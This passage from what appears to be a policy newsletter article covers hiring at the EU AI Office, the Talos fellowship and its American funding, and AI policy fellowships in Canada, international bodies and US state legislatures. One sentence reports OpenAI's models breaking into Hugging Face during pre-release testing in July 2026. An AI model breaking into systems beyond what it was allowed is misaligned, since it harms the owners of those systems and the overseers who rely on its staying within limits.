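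Slow hiring may matter as much. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates have taken other jobs while waiting months for an answer. (The institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, helps fund Transformer's publisher.) Applicants to the 2027 call could also wait anywhere from four months to well over a year, because they had to express interest by 8 September 2026 for posts that the Commission expects to fill during 2027, if the budget allows. They first register in a database. When a post comes up, the Commission may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test or an interview, but passing doesn't guarantee an offer.

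Those who get an offer start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. By the end, they should know a lot about how AI companies respond to investigations, and they will have to find another job, quite possibly at one of those companies. A permanent post would avoid this, but the competition for one takes longer and tests general ability more than knowledge of AI.

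The 2027 call covers about 40 jobs for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Relevant technical backgrounds include model evaluation, AI chips, cybersecurity and forecasting. Lawyers need a law degree and two or three years' experience in areas such as EU digital law or product safety, including hands-on compliance work. A 40-hour course wouldn't qualify a graduate without that experience for the legal posts, though a lawyer who took the course at the weekend might qualify.

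Even 40 new hires would leave the office smaller than its critics want. The two units that will receive most of them employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, so they would have about 111 if nobody left. Axel Voss, a German MEP, has called for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. Eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Neither target comes with a published calculation of how much work each person could do.

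More staff would solve only some of the office's problems. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI Act's reach was unclear because it generally exempts tests that companies run before releasing a model, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Extra investigators couldn't have changed that exemption, because MEPs and national governments would have to agree to amend the Act.

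### Languages, passports and national ministries

Citizenship and language rules shrink the AI Office's pool of candidates regardless of pay. Applicants must know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to do the job, which excludes an Irish engineer who speaks only English but not a French engineer with good English. British citizens lost their automatic eligibility when the United Kingdom left the EU, although AISI can still recruit technical staff from every EU country. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office, and at least two people had moved the other way by autumn 2025.

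The Commission also tries to employ people from all 27 member states. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told Transformer that he thought this was an unwritten political wish rather than a fixed rule. It has since been at least partly put in writing in the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), an AI Office vacancy notice that refers to a list of under-represented member states. A mix of nationalities helps an office that has to enforce the same law in Lisbon and Tallinn, but seeking one makes hiring harder when only a few dozen Europeans have the right technical background and most of them live in two or three countries.

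National governments offer a way round some of this by lending staff. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*, Moltzau joined the AI Office on the day it opened, as an expert on loan from Norway's digitalisation ministry, and led its work on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. Norway isn't an EU member, so the loan brought in someone from outside the Union's normal recruiting area. A later version of his profile at the Centre lists him at the Norwegian government's AI unit, which presumably now benefits from what he learned in Brussels.

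Europeans who want to work on AI policy should consider a post at home before one in Brussels. National ministries negotiate EU laws and lend officials to the Commission, and national authorities enforce much of the AI Act. Both work mostly in the national language. An English-language fellowship in Brussels won't prepare someone to question a hospital in Kraków about the AI system it uses to assess patients, and an American programme can't supply Polish speakers just by paying more.

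### Talos and American money

The Talos Network, a nonprofit, trains about 50 people a year for AI policy work in Europe. Fellows spend eight weeks in an online reading group with guest speakers and then a week in Brussels. *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, by Mason-Williams, describes workshops there on how the EU makes policy and how to pitch and communicate a proposal. Officials from the AI Office also spoke to his group, and the week ended with drinks in a square where people from the European Parliament go after work.

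Talos then matches its strongest fellows with placements of four to six months. It pays for them, as the Centre for Future Generations, a host, confirms in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. A junior fellow's six-month placement costs about €20,000 (around $24,000), while Horizon pays a junior fellow $39,000 for the same period. In 2026 Talos also planned to begin training people with ten or more years' experience. It budgets €50,000 for a year's senior placement, less than a third of what a Horizon senior fellow earns, so these placements may attract mainly people who can afford a large pay cut.

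Talos's model is close to Horizon's, but its hosts are different. Of the 13 hosts Talos named in late 2025, 12 were think tanks or other nonprofits, and the other was the OECD's AI policy group. The list was incomplete, and Talos says it also places people in governments, but it named no ministry, parliament or EU institution. Horizon and TechCongress, by contrast, can name dozens of congressional offices.

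Talos thinks its funding is part of the reason. Most of its money has come from Coefficient Giving, Horizon's largest donor. Talos says public institutions can be sensitive about who pays an outside fellow, and that some face legal or internal obstacles to taking people funded entirely by one American donor. It asked for €200,000 from other sources to pay for placements in European governments.

Talos made this argument while raising money, and it lists the importance of funding sources among its uncertainties. It says only that early evidence suggests the source matters, though not for every post. Governments could also be refusing fellows because they prefer to choose their own staff, whoever pays. But a nonprofit has little reason to tell donors that its main supporter's name deters hosts unless it has had some trouble placing fellows for that reason.

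The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records the institute's $129,000 grant to Talos in July 2026. That gives Talos another donor, but the institute is also American and has hosted Talos fellows. A European ministry that dislikes foreign money, or money from people with strong views on AI, won't be much more reassured. Money from a European foundation or government, which Talos hopes to raise, might help more.

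Many Talos alumni eventually enter public institutions, and some work at the AI Office. The Commission employs them there after they pass its tests and meet its rules on conflicts of interest. Although donors paid for their preparation, they receive a public salary to enforce the law. Critics such as Tim Stretton would probably still want to know who trained them, but Stretton's main objection to congressional fellows wouldn't apply.

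Talos's account of its success is open to the same doubt as Horizon's. A reader who replied to its appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risks of AI than the people employers would otherwise have hired. Talos may have a stronger case than Horizon, because nationality and language rules leave Brussels with fewer qualified candidates, so more of the jobs its fellows take might otherwise have stayed empty.

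### Canada, Asia and international bodies

Courses seem easier than placements to adapt to other countries. The *Canadian AI Policy Course* accepts BlueDot Impact's governance course as enough background, so it can skip the basics and teach students how to take part in Canadian policy debates. It doesn't require experience or a degree in policy, but its organisers look for people who could produce original policy work afterwards. A similar course in another country would mostly need new material on who writes the laws there and which officials read outside research.

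Mila, a research institute in Montreal, uses short research posts instead. In August 2025 it welcomed the 13 members of its first AI policy fellowship, which brings people from other disciplines to work with its AI researchers on policy questions (Mila, 2025). ERA also lists one of them, Moritz von Knebel, among its alumni and gives his employer as the Institute for Law & AI. So at least one person has taken part in programmes in more than one country, and the new fellowship doesn't necessarily add 13 new people to the field.

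The two Canadian programmes are good evidence that the training can be copied. Neither reports how many participants went on to influence a government decision, so they don't yet show that the training changes policy.

India, Japan, Singapore and several other countries have set up institutes similar to AISI, according to The Indian Express. These institutes create jobs, but we can't infer from their existence how they fill them. Singapore could hire experienced engineers, for instance, while India could move officials from other departments. Washington-style fellowships would help only where employers struggle to find candidates and will accept someone from an outside programme.

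International bodies are more open to researchers on loan from other organizations. The OECD has hosted people from GovAI and Talos. Claire Dennis used her ERA fellowship to study what the United Nations could do about the most advanced AI, and wrote a report with people from the UN University and the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank. These bodies rarely make binding rules, so their member governments have less to fear from an outsider who helps with a report.

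### US state capitals

Legislative advisers paid by outside funders suit American state capitals better than Europe, because state legislatures divide power much as Congress does. Individual members write bills, committees amend them, and many offices have few technical staff. For more than a decade, California has had a fellowship that places scientists in its legislature, modelled on the AAAS programme in Washington. Govern For America, one of the programmes the People Lab studied, also works with state governments, though not specifically on AI.

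Each person placed through a state fellowship can also have more influence. A few states have passed laws on AI developers, while Congress has passed almost none, and one legislator with a good adviser may be able to get a bill passed in a single session. OpenAI's recent hiring for its state policy team suggests that companies have noticed this.

A nonprofit placing fellows in the Texas Legislature couldn't copy the TechCongress timetable. The legislature holds a regular session of at most 140 days every second year, and the next one starts on 12 January 2027. A fellow who arrived in Austin that month, spent three weeks in orientation and then looked for an office until the end of February would miss about a third of the session. The following regular session isn't until 2029. A Texas programme would have to train its fellows the previous autumn and have offices ready to take them within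 weeks of the November election, when some new members would still be hiring their first staff.
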